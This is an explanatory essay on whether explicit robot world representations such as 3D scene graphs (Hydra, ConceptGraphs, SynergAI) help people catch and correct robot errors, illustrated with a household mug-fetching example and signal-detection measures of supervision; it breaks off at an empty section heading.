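# Explicit World Representations as a Way for People to Supervise Robots

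## What a person needs in order to supervise a robot through its world representation

A robot that works among people stores an account of its surroundings, called its world representation, which records what exists, where it is, what state it is in and how things relate. The robot's planner, the software that turns a goal into a sequence of steps, uses this account. In some robots the account consists of named parts, such as objects, rooms, goals and intended paths, and a person can see the same parts on a screen. Designers hope this lets ordinary users supervise the robot by noticing when it is about to do the wrong thing and correcting it first. Whether this works depends on people as well as robots, so the test is whether users catch and correct faults, which is different from whether they feel better informed.

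### Three ways to fetch the wrong cup

Suppose Maria's blue coffee mug is on a kitchen shelf next to her husband's white one. She asks a household robot for "my coffee mug" and it brings her the wrong cup. Several different faults could cause this mistake.

A misaligned plan, one that would not do what the person wants, can result from a false belief, a misread goal or bad steps. A false belief is a wrong entry in the record, and "belief" here means nothing more mental than that. If the record lists the white mug as Maria's, the robot will end up with the white mug even if its goal is right and its planning is sound. A misread goal can occur even when the record is right about both mugs, if the software turns Maria's words into the wrong goal, such as "any mug with coffee in it". The steps can be bad even when the record and the goal are both right. For example, the plan might push the front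 row of cups aside to make room for the gripper, then close the gripper on the spot where the blue mug stood before the push, where the white one now stands.

Planning researchers divide the problem in much the same way. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) describe a planning problem as a current state, a goal state and a domain theory, which is roughly the set of rules about what actions do. These parts don't match the three faults perfectly, because a planner with a wrong rule about pushing cups arguably also has a false belief, about actions rather than mugs. Maria's practical concern is where she would have to look for the fault.

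A false belief is the easiest of the three to show, because Maria can read it in the record. People did this kind of checking in the user study in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026). While a robot explored, they looked at its camera images with the labels it had assigned, and accepted or rejected each one by keyboard. Maria can spot a misread goal only if the display includes the goal, because even a perfect map of the kitchen would not show it.

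Bad plans are harder to spot, because steps that each look sensible can together have a bad result. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets users play a plan step by step in a physics simulation before the real arms move, so they can see whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin lands inside it or falls off the side.

Some failures don't show up in any record beforehand. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes slips (the robot fumbles the object), lapses (it freezes) and mistakes (it picks the wrong object or destination). Inspecting the record in advance helps with mistakes, but it would not normally warn Maria that the robot is about to drop her mug.

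### What there is to look at

All this assumes an explicit representation, made of named parts that a person can inspect and edit. A common form is the 3D scene graph, whose nodes are things or places in space and whose edges are the relations between them. The alternative is a latent representation, which consists of numbers inside a neural network, none of which alone stands for the blue mug or its owner. Vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions, mostly use latent representations. Schroder and colleagues call these models "black-boxes" that limit a user's ability to check a plan before the robot carries it out. Researchers can probe such networks to learn what they encode, but in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) say the results are often too technical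 for users.

Many systems combine parts that people can read with parts they can't. In SHRIMP, a large language model writes the plan as a list of named steps with adjustable settings, which the robot then executes. Nobody can read the process that produces the list, so the user can see what the robot will do but not why the model chose it. That may well be enough to notice that the robot is about to pick up the wrong cup.

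The literature also blurs several terms for what an observer can tell about a robot. Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer the robot's goal from what it does or shows. For arm motion, there is a formula for legibility based on the probability of the true goal given the movement so far. Predictability is whether an observer who already knows the goal can foresee the plan. An arm that moves straight toward the gap between two mugs and veers off at the last moment may be predictable to someone who knows it is reaching for the blue one, but nearly illegible to someone who doesn't. Maria is in the second position whenever she worries about a misread goal, because she knows what she asked for but not how the software interpreted it.

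"Transparency" has the least settled meaning of these terms. Chakraborti and colleagues list it as another name for legibility, following earlier work on "transparent planning". Mazzola and colleagues use it as an umbrella term that covers everything from movement to decision making and world representations, with legibility as one part. The broad sense fits a transparency display, an interface that shows a robot's beliefs, goals, reasons, plans or uncertainty. None of these properties makes a plan correct, and a robot can be legible while heading for the wrong mug.

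### The chain from record to correction

A display can prevent the wrong delivery only if the representation contains the relevant fact and the display is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually determines the robot's behaviour. Maria then has to look at the display, understand it, compare it with what she knows or wants, and intervene in time. If each of these six conditions held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, all six would hold only about 53% of the time.

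Research on human oversight of AI has produced similar lists of conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) covers whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, whether the overseer can act, and whether a workable intervention exists. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires the overseer to have causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. For robots, it seems worth listing faithfulness as a separate condition, because a display can be clear and complete even if the robot does not base its actions on what the display shows.

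If the robot's record lists two mugs but not their owners, Maria cannot use it to catch a mistake about ownership. A lack of faithfulness is harder to notice. The screen might highlight the blue mug while a separate learned grasping routine, working directly from the camera, picks up the white one. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations from language models can also be convincing yet fail to reflect the system's internal reasoning.

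The supervisor also has to be watching. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes a service robot whose users press a button when something goes wrong. The button worked for failures that the robot could not detect itself, but the paper acknowledges that users who are not watching constantly may catch fewer of them. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at watching for long periods. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A related problem is complacency, which means checking a machine's output less than the risk of error calls for. A complacent supervisor may be alert but have stopped opening the display because the last fifty plans were fine.

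Researchers in a laboratory can easily overestimate how well people will understand a robot. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) had a mobile robot signal five messages, such as "error" or "about to turn", through lights or a small humanoid that spoke and gestured. People who watched videos online read 65% of the messages correctly, while visitors to a science museum, who had the robot in front of them, read 35% correctly. Most people can evidently fail to understand signals that seem obvious to the designers. These were also single messages, much simpler than a map of a house.

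A person who understands the display must also compare it with what they know and be willing to trust their own knowledge when the two conflict. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a healthcare robot announces that it is 4 PM and time for the user's medication, while the user remembers the time as 5 PM. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 113 chose the robot's.

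In half of the videos, the robot also displayed its records, which showed that someone had edited the schedule from a shared family account. Displaying the records raised the share of participants who thought another person had altered the information from 5% to 35%, but it did not significantly change what they decided to do. With the records displayed, 52 of 83 participants followed the robot, compared with 61 of 83 without them.

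Wang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency toward overtrust, which is relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants. That label is a little strong, since participants were imagining themselves in someone else's kitchen and could not know which time was correct. The study does show that people followed a record they doubted.

Finally, the person needs to be able to intervene in time. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that does not work a "pseudo-option", but a person can also press a working one too late. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) had 33 people tell a robot which object to put on which plate and say "stop" if it went wrong. In two thirds of the trials, the researchers made the robot take the wrong object or choose the wrong plate. In one condition, the robot's screen eyes showed a reflection of whatever it was attending to, so a wrong plate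 appeared in them well before the arm reached it.

Participants stopped the robot at 9.47 seconds on average with the reflections and at 10.32 seconds without them. The gap could have been far larger for wrong-plate errors, where the earliest stop came at 4.29 seconds with reflections and at 14.09 seconds with plain eyes. Most participants seemed to notice the wrong plate early and then wait for the arm to confirm it. Waiting was reasonable because a robot may look at a plate without planning to use it, but it used up most of the warning time.

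### Counting what people catch

The share of decisions a supervisor gets right is a poor measure of their performance, though it is the natural one to use. If 10 of 100 plans are faulty, a supervisor who approves all 100 without reading them is right 90% of the time but catches none of the faulty ones.

Two numbers repair this. The detection rate is the share of faulty plans (or beliefs) that the person flags as faulty. The false alarm rate is the share of sound ones that they wrongly flag. Both come from signal detection theory, a framework for judgments about whether a signal is present in noise, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to the oversight of AI. Here are four invented supervisors of the same 100 plans:

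| Supervisor | Faulty plans flagged (of 10) | Sound plans flagged (of 90) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Flags readily | 8 | 18 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Flags reluctantly | 5 | 4 | 50% | 4% | 91% |
| Flags everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The supervisor who flags readily catches eight faults in ten but has a worse overall score than the one who never looks, so the overall score is misleading. The detection rate alone would also mislead, because a supervisor who flags everything has a perfect one.

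The supervisors in the two middle rows are about equally good at telling faulty from sound, but one wants more evidence before flagging. Neither rate shows this by itself. Signal detection theory calls the ability to tell faulty from sound sensitivity, and the amount of evidence a person wants before flagging the criterion. Sensitivity is d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. It is about 1.7 for both supervisors.

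A new display could therefore raise the detection rate just by lowering people's threshold for reporting an error. If a study doesn't report the false alarm rate, its readers can't distinguish this from a better ability to spot errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes the same problem in research on AI advice, where scores for accuracy and reliance hide shifts in the threshold. The better threshold depends on the stakes, since a robot that brings the wrong cup has to make a second trip to the kitchen, while one that brings the wrong medicine bottle may cause serious harm.

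### Why asking people is not enough

Many studies of robot displays ask participants how much they trusted the system, which version they preferred, or how well they felt they understood it. Schroder and colleagues, for example, report that 35 users perceived more control and transparency with SHRIMP than with a version that hid the plan. Such ratings are useful for evaluating a product, but people can rate a display higher even when they detect fewer errors with it.

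The clearest demonstration is a study by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, in which people judged whether a pictured meal exceeded a given fat content, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed similar plates. Of the 65 people who saw both, 65% trusted the ingredient lists more and 63% preferred them. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% with the similar plates. Reported understanding did not differ between the two, so a designer who relied on the questionnaires would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors with them.

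People who can predict what a model will do may still fail to catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's inner arithmetic, and others saw only its predictions. In the first experiment, people who saw the arithmetic of a two-factor model were the best at working out what it would predict. But seeing the arithmetic made people worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

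The researchers attribute the effect to information overload, in which displaying more information makes a person's judgement slower or worse. People busy with the numbers apparently did not notice that the apartment was unusual. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but nearly disappeared for people who also saw a one-line notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

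## Hydra: building a scene graph that people and planners can read

Before Maria can check a robot's record of her kitchen, a program has to build that record from camera images. Hydra, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does this while the robot moves around. Hughes, Chang and Carlone (2022) present it as the first real-time system for building a layered 3D scene graph. Each of its steps affects what a supervisor sees on the screen, and each can introduce errors.

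### A kitchen written out as a graph

Research groups define scene graphs in slightly different ways. Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), in *3D Scene Graphs*, a survey of the field, fit the variants under one definition:

G = (V, V_g, V_f, E, E_f, [L])

V is the set of nodes and E is the set of edges. The grounding function V_g gives the points of the 3D map that each node occupies, which ties the word "mug" to a spot on a shelf. V_f attaches attributes such as colour to nodes, and E_f attaches attributes such as the relation "on" to edges. L, in brackets because it is optional, sorts the nodes into layers. Any of these parts can vary with time, so a graph could record that a mug was on the shelf in the morning and on the table by noon.

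Here is Maria's kitchen in this form, with invented positions in metres from one corner of the room:

| Node | Layer | Label | Position | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Building | home | (2.0, 1.5, 1.2) | |
| R1 | Room | kitchen | (2.0, 1.5, 1.2) | |
| P1 | Place | free space by the shelf | (1.0, 1.0, 0.6) | clear for 0.6 m around |
| P2 | Place | free space by the table | (3.0, 1.5, 0.7) | clear for 0.7 m around |
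| O1 | Object | shelf | (1.0, 0.2, 1.4) | |
| O2 | Object | mug | (0.8, 0.2, 1.5) | blue |
| O3 | Object | mug | (1.2, 0.2, 1.5) | white |
| O4 | Object | table | (3.0, 2.6, 0.7) | |

| Edges | Relation |
|---|---|
| B1 to R1; R1 to P1; R1 to P2 | contains |
| P1 to P2 | the robot can drive straight between them |
| P1 to O1, O2 and O3; P2 to O4 | is the nearest place to |
| O2 to O1; O3 to O1 | is on |

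Here V has eight members and E has ten. V_f(O2) is the label "mug" and the colour blue, and V_g(O2) is the set of map points on the blue mug's surface. A place node stands for a bubble of free space, and the robot navigates by moving from one bubble to the next.

The colours and "is on" edges in the tables come from other systems. Hydra's own graph stores a label, a centre and a bounding box for each object, and its edges mostly express containment, closeness or a clear path. It also stores the robot's path and a mesh (a surface made of small triangles), which the tables omit. Neither the tables nor Hydra's graph records which mug belongs to Maria.

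*Foundations of Spatial Perception for Robotics* (Hughes, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a longer account of Hydra, argues that robots need the layers to save memory. In its example, storing five labels for each of 336 map cells takes 1,680 entries. Storing each label once, at the level where it applies, takes 355 entries and 354 links and loses no information. The layers should also help Maria, who can open the kitchen in the scene graph without scrolling through the bedroom.

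### From finished scans to a moving robot

Iro Armeni and colleagues brought 3D scene graphs into computer vision in 2019, with the first algorithms for turning a labelled mesh of a building into a graph. They designed the graphs more for visualisation and interaction with people than for navigation, so the graphs did not represent free space. Their method also needed a complete mesh of the building beforehand.

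Kimera, an earlier system from the same laboratory as Hydra, built the graph directly from sensor data and added places that a robot could move through. It still ran offline and processed a detailed map of the whole environment each time, so its running time grew with the size of the building and passed 40 seconds for moderately sized scenes. It would also have had to rebuild the graph from scratch whenever the robot corrected its estimate of where it had been.

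Hydra avoids most of this work by keeping the detailed map only for the 8 metres around the robot. On a small computer of the kind robots carry, it updated the objects in 75 milliseconds on average, the places in 33 and the rooms in 55. This is fast enough to give a supervisor a graph that stays current as the robot moves.

### How Hydra builds the graph

Hydra first estimates the robot's path from its camera and motion sensor. For selected camera frames, an off-the-shelf neural network gives every pixel a label such as "table" or "wall", and Hydra uses depth measurements to turn the pixels into labelled points in space. It collects these points in a grid of cubes called voxels, which were 10 cm wide in the tests. Each voxel holds a probability for every label, and Hydra updates the probabilities as new views come in. A voxel on the blue mug might reach a probability of 55% for "mug" and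 40% for "vase".

Hydra then converts the grid into the mesh and gives each mesh point only its most likely label. The entry "55% mug, 40% vase" becomes "mug", and the finished graph doesn't show that there was a 40% chance of it being a vase.

To find objects, Hydra groups nearby mesh points that share a label and draws a box around each group. If a new object has the same label as an existing one and overlaps it, Hydra merges the two. Maria's mugs would be difficult for Hydra because a mug is about as wide as a single voxel. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the mesh describes small objects poorly, and observed that Hydra tends to lump neighbouring objects together, such as a dining table and its chairs. The kitchen graph above therefore probably shows more detail than Hydra could record, at least at the resolution they tested.

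Hydra derives places from the shape of the free space. It finds the voxels that are equally far from at least two obstacles, which form a kind of skeleton running down the middle of corridors and through doorways. It then thins this skeleton into a manageable number of place nodes, each labeled with its distance to the nearest obstacle.

Hydra uses those distances to divide the building into rooms. If the walls grew thicker, the doorways would close first, leaving separate rooms. Hydra imitates this by deleting places that are too close to an obstacle. The middle of an 80 cm doorway is 40 cm from the frame, so deleting every place with less than 50 cm of clearance removes it and separates the kitchen from the hall. Doorways vary in width, so the 2022 version tries ten cutoffs between 45 cm and 1.2 m and takes the median number of rooms. The later version looks for a number of rooms that stays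 the same over a wide range of cutoffs. Both can fail in an open-plan home, where there may be no doorway between the kitchen and the living room.

The 2022 version found rooms without naming them. The later version adds a neural network that infers each room's name from the objects inside and the neighbouring rooms. For example, a room with a fridge and an oven is probably a kitchen. Room naming was the weakest part of the system. Across five test scenes and several image-labelling networks, the average share of correct room names ranged from 15% to 48%. The room-naming network was trained on other buildings, mostly homes, and did poorly in places such as an office.

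The last steps deal with drift, the accumulation of small errors in the robot's estimated path. When the robot returns to the kitchen after a tour of the house, Hydra may put the kitchen a metre away from its first position, and the graph then contains two kitchens. Hydra detects such a return, known as a loop closure, by comparing the robot's surroundings with those at earlier points on its path. It compares the layout of free space, then the mix of objects, then the appearance of the images. When it finds a match, it tries to line up the two views and discards the match if they don't fit.

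A confirmed match triggers a correction of the whole graph. Hydra looks for the set of poses (positions and orientations) T that minimises

Σ ‖T_i⁻¹T_j − E_ij‖²

where the sum runs over linked pairs of nodes. T_i⁻¹T_j is the pose of node j relative to node i in the corrected map, E_ij is the relative pose that the robot originally measured, and the full formula gives more weight to more reliable measurements. The effect is to spread the one-metre error over the whole tour, so that no single stretch of the map has to bend much. Hydra then moves the mesh and the objects to match, merges duplicates and works out the rooms again.

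Here too, merging depends on the label. If the network labelled O2 a mug on the first visit and a vase on the second, the graph would keep both objects in the same spot. A person could fairly easily notice the two overlapping boxes on a screen, but Hydra's rule would not merge them.

The object layer is better than the room names. In a simulated apartment, 68% of the objects that Hydra recorded were within half a metre of a real object, and it found 54% of the real ones. When the researchers replaced the image-labelling network with perfect labels, these figures rose to about 96% and 82%, so much of the error came from labelling the images. The figures don't measure whether the objects had the right labels. A half-metre margin is also precise enough for finding a sofa, but not for telling apart two mugs that are 40 cm apart.

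### Labels without a fixed list

Hydra can use only the labels that its image network learned. If "mug" is not one of them, no mug will appear in the graph. Open-vocabulary systems remove this limit by using large pretrained models to describe whatever the camera captures.

*ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023) starts with a model that outlines objects in each image without naming them. A second model turns each outlined region into a list of numbers that captures what it looks like. When regions from different images overlap in space and have similar numbers, the system merges them into one object. Once the robot has finished looking around, a vision-language model describes each object in each of its ten best views, and GPT-4 condenses the descriptions into one caption.

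GPT-4 also writes the edges. The system picks pairs of objects whose boxes overlap, then removes some of them so that *n* objects have at most *n* − 1 edges. GPT-4 receives the captions and positions of each remaining pair and proposes a relation, such as "a on b" or "a backpack may be stored in a closet". It does not receive the images at this stage, so it cannot tell when a caption is wrong.

To measure accuracy, Gu and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each caption and counted it as correct if at least two approved. By this standard, 71% of the captions and 88% of the edges were correct. Most of the errors came from LLaVA, the early vision-language model they used, and newer models would presumably do better.

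At these rates, if errors were independent, a plan that depends on two captions and the edge between them would have all three right only about 44% of the time (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.88). The errors probably aren't independent, since a cluttered corner is likely to produce several together, but a plan can easily depend on more than three entries.

Open vocabularies also change what Maria has to check. A caption such as "blue ceramic mug with a chipped handle" gives her more information than "mug" and lets her recognise the object without looking at coordinates. But a fluent, specific caption can also be wrong, and she may find it more convincing than a wrong one-word label.

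### Handing the graph to a planner

A planner has to work out which node the instruction refers to and how to reach it. Ray, Arkin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*, use a language model to identify the node and translate the instruction into a goal in PDDL, a standard formal language for planning problems. "Bring me the bag from the lounge" becomes (OBJ-IN-PLACE O1 PSTART), meaning that object O1 should end up at the user's location. A conventional planning program then searches for steps that achieve this goal.

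The language model needs some access to the graph to know that the bag is O1. The simplest method is to put the whole graph in the prompt as text, which works for one kitchen. Ray and colleagues also tested a graph of an outdoor camp about a kilometre across, with 314 objects, 15,944 places and 124 regions. Written out in full, that graph came to about 17 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), more than the models of the time could take in.

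SayPlan, a planner from 2023, deals with this by starting from a collapsed graph. The language model might first receive only the list of rooms in Maria's house. It can expand the kitchen to see its contents, collapse it again if nothing there is relevant, and try another room. When it has found what it needs, it writes a high-level plan, and a standard shortest-path algorithm fills in the route. The search depends on accurate room names, because a model looking for a mug is unlikely to expand a kitchen labelled "bathroom". SayPlan takes a ready-made graph as input, so whoever builds the graph has to label the rooms correctly.

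Ray and colleagues instead put the graph in a database and have the language model write queries in Cypher, a language for searching graphs. To find the bag, the model queries for every object of type "bag" inside a room of type "lounge". The database can also count objects and measure distances, which the language model would otherwise have to do. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly and the share of instructions translated into the right goal, for the camp and one floor of an academic building with 65 objects.

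| Method and language model | Questions, indoor | Questions, camp | Instructions, indoor | Instructions, camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph as text, GPT-4.1 | 75% | 33% | 65% | 41% |
| Database queries, GPT-4.1 | 85% | 77% | 65% | 56% |
| Database queries, Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 83% | 88% | 80% |

The queries made the biggest difference on the large graph. The queries and their results also took only about 4,000 tokens per instruction, compared with about 582,000 for even a trimmed text version of the camp.

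These models are from 2025, and current ones should score higher. The best of them still turned one in five camp instructions into the wrong goal. The test took the graph as given and scored only the translation. Checking the graph would not reveal these errors, because they are in the goal.

A robot can reduce such errors by asking the user questions. Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, built SG-CoT, which uses the scene graph to detect ambiguous instructions. Its language model has two search functions, one for nodes and one for edges. It searches, reads the result and searches again until it can act or ask a question. If no object fits the description, it should report that the object is missing. If several fit, it should ask which one the user means.

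In 400 simulated trials with blocks and bowls, SG-CoT with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 78% of the tasks, compared with 68% for the best earlier method. It noticed missing objects in 96% of the relevant trials and duplicates in 77%. But it completed only 51% of the tasks with duplicates, fewer than the earlier method's 62%. The researchers explain that with two red blocks on the table, the model can simply pick one, and the action still fits the instruction. Maria faces the same problem with two mugs on a shelf.

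### One wrong label in the kitchen

Suppose the captioning model labels O2, Maria's blue mug, as a "vase". Everything else in the kitchen graph is correct. Maria asks for "my coffee mug".

The language model searches for mugs and gets one result, O3. If both labels had been right, the search would have returned two mugs, and a system like SG-CoT would have had a reason to ask which was hers. With one result, there is apparently nothing to ask about. The language model sets the goal that O3 should be where Maria is, and the planner produces a perfectly good plan:

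1. Drive from P2 to P1.
2. Pick up O3, the mug on the shelf.
3. Drive back to P2.
4. Hand over O3.

Maria gets her husband's white mug. The robot never touched the mislabeled object, but the wrong label caused this mistake by hiding the ambiguity.

Whether Maria could have caught this mistake depends on what the screen shows. If it shows only the plan, she reads "pick up the mug on the shelf", which is what she asked for. If it adds the colour, she would probably notice that "white mug" is wrong. If it shows the whole kitchen, she sees a box labelled "mug" next to one labelled "vase". She doesn't own a vase, so she may notice the error, but only if she reads labels that seem unrelated to her request.

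Maria would not find the error in a display that shows only the part of the graph the plan uses, because that part is entirely correct. Limiting the display this way is a common and sensible way to avoid clutter, but it would be better to include objects that nearly matched, or at least a line such as "1 mug found", which Maria would know to be false.

Ray and colleagues demonstrated something close to this on a real robot. Before giving any command, the user asked the robot which objects it had recorded, how many there were and where they were. The answers revealed that the graph listed a bag as a bicycle. The user corrected this in plain language, and the robot updated its database and then fetched the bag. The demonstration shows that a plain-language correction can change the robot's plan, but it was a single staged scenario, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would think to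 ask. Other systems, such as SynergAI, are designed mainly to let people correct the graph.

### How far "interpretable" goes

Rotondi and colleagues describe scene graphs as "compact, interpretable, and queryable". "Interpretable" is fair for a single entry, because Maria can read "white mug, on the shelf" and check it against the shelf. She could not do that with the numbers inside a neural network.

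It is much less fair to call a whole scene graph readable. Ray and colleagues say that people find it hard to inspect one directly, which is partly why they let users ask questions instead. About 97% of the nodes in their camp graph are places, which are unnamed patches of ground about a metre across. A display can hide that layer, but the person then relies on the designer's choice of what to hide.

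A readable entry can also be wrong, and the graph gives little help in finding the wrong ones. According to Rotondi and colleagues, most systems that track changing scenes keep a single estimate of the state of the world, and few represent how uncertain their labels are. Hydra has label probabilities at an early stage and then drops them. If the screen showed "mug (55%)" next to one object and "table (99%)" next to another, Maria would know to check the mug first. Without these probabilities, she has to treat every entry as equally doubtful, so in practice she probably checks none of them.

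The survey also describes how errors pass from one stage to the next. A mistake in outlining objects can produce a duplicate, a fragment or a missing node. This also causes errors in the edges, because a relation between two objects cannot be right if one of them is really half a sofa. Maria then sees a strange relation on the screen and cannot tell that a bad outline in one image caused it.

Researchers rarely measure which errors in the graph lead to bad plans. Rotondi and colleagues report that most papers test the quality of the graph and the success of the robot separately, often on different data. In the SG-CoT experiments, removing all the edges from the graph lowered the success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78% to 44%. The relations clearly mattered, but deleting all of them reveals little about the effect of one wrong label among many right ones.

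In the systems above, the graph is faithful in the sense that it determines which object the robot goes for, because the planner has no other source for this. It has less influence on what the robot does once it reaches the shelf. Rotondi and colleagues find that research on robots that handle objects uses the graph mainly to locate the target. They would like it to play a larger role in vision-language-action models, which usually work only from the current image and the instruction.

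### What the graph leaves out

Hydra's graph describes the surroundings and contains no goals. In Ray and colleagues' system, the goal is in a separate PDDL file, and any reasons for choosing it are in the text the language model wrote while producing it. A display for Maria would have to add both to the graph.

The graph also omits whatever the robot has not seen. If Maria's mug is in the dishwasher, it has no node, and a search for mugs will return only her husband's. Some research systems add "blind nodes" for objects that are probably in a room but that the robot hasn't observed. Ray and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a fire hydrant is missing from the graph but stands near a rock the robot knows about. The user can describe the hydrant, and the system then has to work out where to add it.

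Most methods also assume that a scene stays mostly still, according to the survey, so the graph may show a mug where it stood an hour ago. Properties that a camera cannot detect are often missing too. The survey's example is a metal bottle that looks the same full or empty, a difference that matters to a robot about to tilt it. Ownership is another such property. Rotondi and colleagues mention that future graphs could store facts about particular people, such as whose desk is by the door.

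Adding all this would make the graph bigger, and the number of relations would grow fastest. The 65 objects on Ray and colleagues' indoor floor form 4,160 ordered pairs, and the 314 objects at the camp form 98,282. Each pair could have several relations, most of them useless. Rotondi and colleagues suggest working out relations only when a task calls for them. This would keep the graph small, but some of the relations a plan relies on wouldn't be in the graph until the robot was already planning, so a supervisor would have less time to check them.

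### Nobody has tested the supervisor

None of the papers on Hydra, ConceptGraphs, SG-CoT or the database interface reports an experiment with human supervisors. The Hydra papers compare the graph with the true layout of the building. In the SG-CoT trials, a program played the user. If the model identified the right kind of ambiguity, the program supplied the missing object; otherwise, the trial failed. A person such as Maria might misunderstand the question or give an unhelpful answer.

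The ConceptGraphs evaluation came closest to measuring how well people catch errors in a scene graph, because crowd workers looked at entries and judged whether they were right. But the researchers treated the workers' votes as the correct answers, so the study could not show how often people miss a wrong label. The workers also had no plan to approve and no reason to hurry. Measuring detection and false alarm rates would require a graph with known errors, a robot about to act on it, and people who have to decide whether to stop the robot.

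## SynergAI: people correcting a robot's scene graph

Suppose Maria opens the kitchen graph and sees that the robot has labelled her blue mug a vase. SynergAI, a system from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, lets users correct such mistakes by clicking on an object and typing what is wrong. *SYNERGAI* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the system with an example in which a user asks for their coffee mug and the robot proposes to fetch a cup. The user replies that this is the milk cup, then clicks on the other one and types that it is for coffee. SynergAI adds both facts to the graph, though a camera could not have supplied either.

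### From a click to a changed entry

SynergAI builds its graph from a scan of the room, much as the systems that caption objects do. It computes relations such as "on" and "left of" from the objects' positions and sizes, and recalculates "left of" when the robot moves.

The user sees the scanned room in 3D next to the graph and can click on an object in either. This lets the user identify an object without knowing what the robot calls it. In the demonstration by Ray and colleagues, the user could fix a bag labelled "bicycle" in plain language. But if Maria types "my mug is the blue one", the software will look for a blue mug and find none, because it has labelled her mug a vase. If she clicks on the mug first, she can write "the marked object" instead.

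A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, handles the typed message. It does not receive the whole graph. Instead it can run eleven small programs, called tools:

| Purpose | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| Looking things up | Find objects by name; list an object's relations; identify the clicked object; find the midpoint between points; find the object closest to a point |
| Changing the graph | Rename objects; change an object's attributes; add a relation; delete a relation |
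| Replying | Pass the relevant objects to the screen; send the answer |

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether the hanger is to the left of the ironing board, and the system cannot find an ironing board. The user clicks on the board and asks what it is. The language model looks up the object and replies that it is a mirror. The user types that the marked item is an ironing board. The model can then call the renaming tool, which writes the new label into the graph. The object's position stays the same, so the system can now work out what is to its left. After a few more messages, it correctly answers that the hanger is to the left of the ironing board.

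None of the four editing tools can add an object that the robot missed, delete one that doesn't exist or split two that the robot has merged. If the scan merged Maria's mug with her husband's, she could select only the combined object and couldn't separate the two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes produces plans and answers that don't match the graph, so correcting an entry doesn't guarantee a correct plan.

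### Ten people and ten scanned rooms

Chen and colleagues tested the system on scans of ten real rooms. They wrote 42 correction tasks, each a question that depended on something the system might have wrong, such as an object's name, shape, material or position. They classed 25 as easy and 17 as hard, based on how many objects each involved. Ten participants practised with the interface and then worked on the tasks for three rooms each, clicking and typing until they thought the system had it right. Afterwards they judged whether each correction had succeeded. A language model also judged the system's answers before and after the corrections.

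| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before correction, judged by the language model | 8.00% | 0% | 4.76% |
| Success after correction, judged by the language model | 72.00% | 47.06% | 61.90% |
| Success after correction, judged by participants | 91.18% | 72.48% | 83.61% |
| Average number of exchanges per task | 3.4 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

When the researchers took away the mouse clicks, participants succeeded less often and needed more steps.

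The rise from 4.76% to 61.90% is the fair comparison, because the language model judged both. The participants' figure is about 22 points higher, and the paper does not explain why. The language model may have been too strict, perhaps rejecting answers that a person would accept as close enough. Or the participants may have been too generous, perhaps counting a task as done once the system confirmed that it had updated the entry. The second possibility is more worrying for supervision, because Maria would stop checking an entry she wrongly thought she had fixed. If the language model was always right, at least a quarter of the corrections that participants accepted had failed.

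The researchers then asked 27 new questions that depended on the corrected facts. One was how many posters a user should buy to put one on every white door, in a room where the system had been missing a door's colour. The success rate rose from 3.70% with the original graphs to 45.68% with the edited ones.

SynergAI also tested giving the language model the correct facts as extra text in its prompt, which raised success only to 25.93%. The participants' edits helped more, even though some of them were wrong. My guess is that the extra text helped less because the tools kept returning the old labels.

 

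More than half of the new questions still got a wrong answer, and the scores don't show whether the graph or the language model's reasoning was at fault.

This experiment measured how well people correct errors, not whether they notice them. The researchers had found the errors in advance and written a question around each one, so a wrong answer showed participants roughly where to look. Maria would get no such hint before the robot set off for the wrong mug. The study also can't provide a false alarm rate, because nearly every task contained an error.

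### Errors that people have to find

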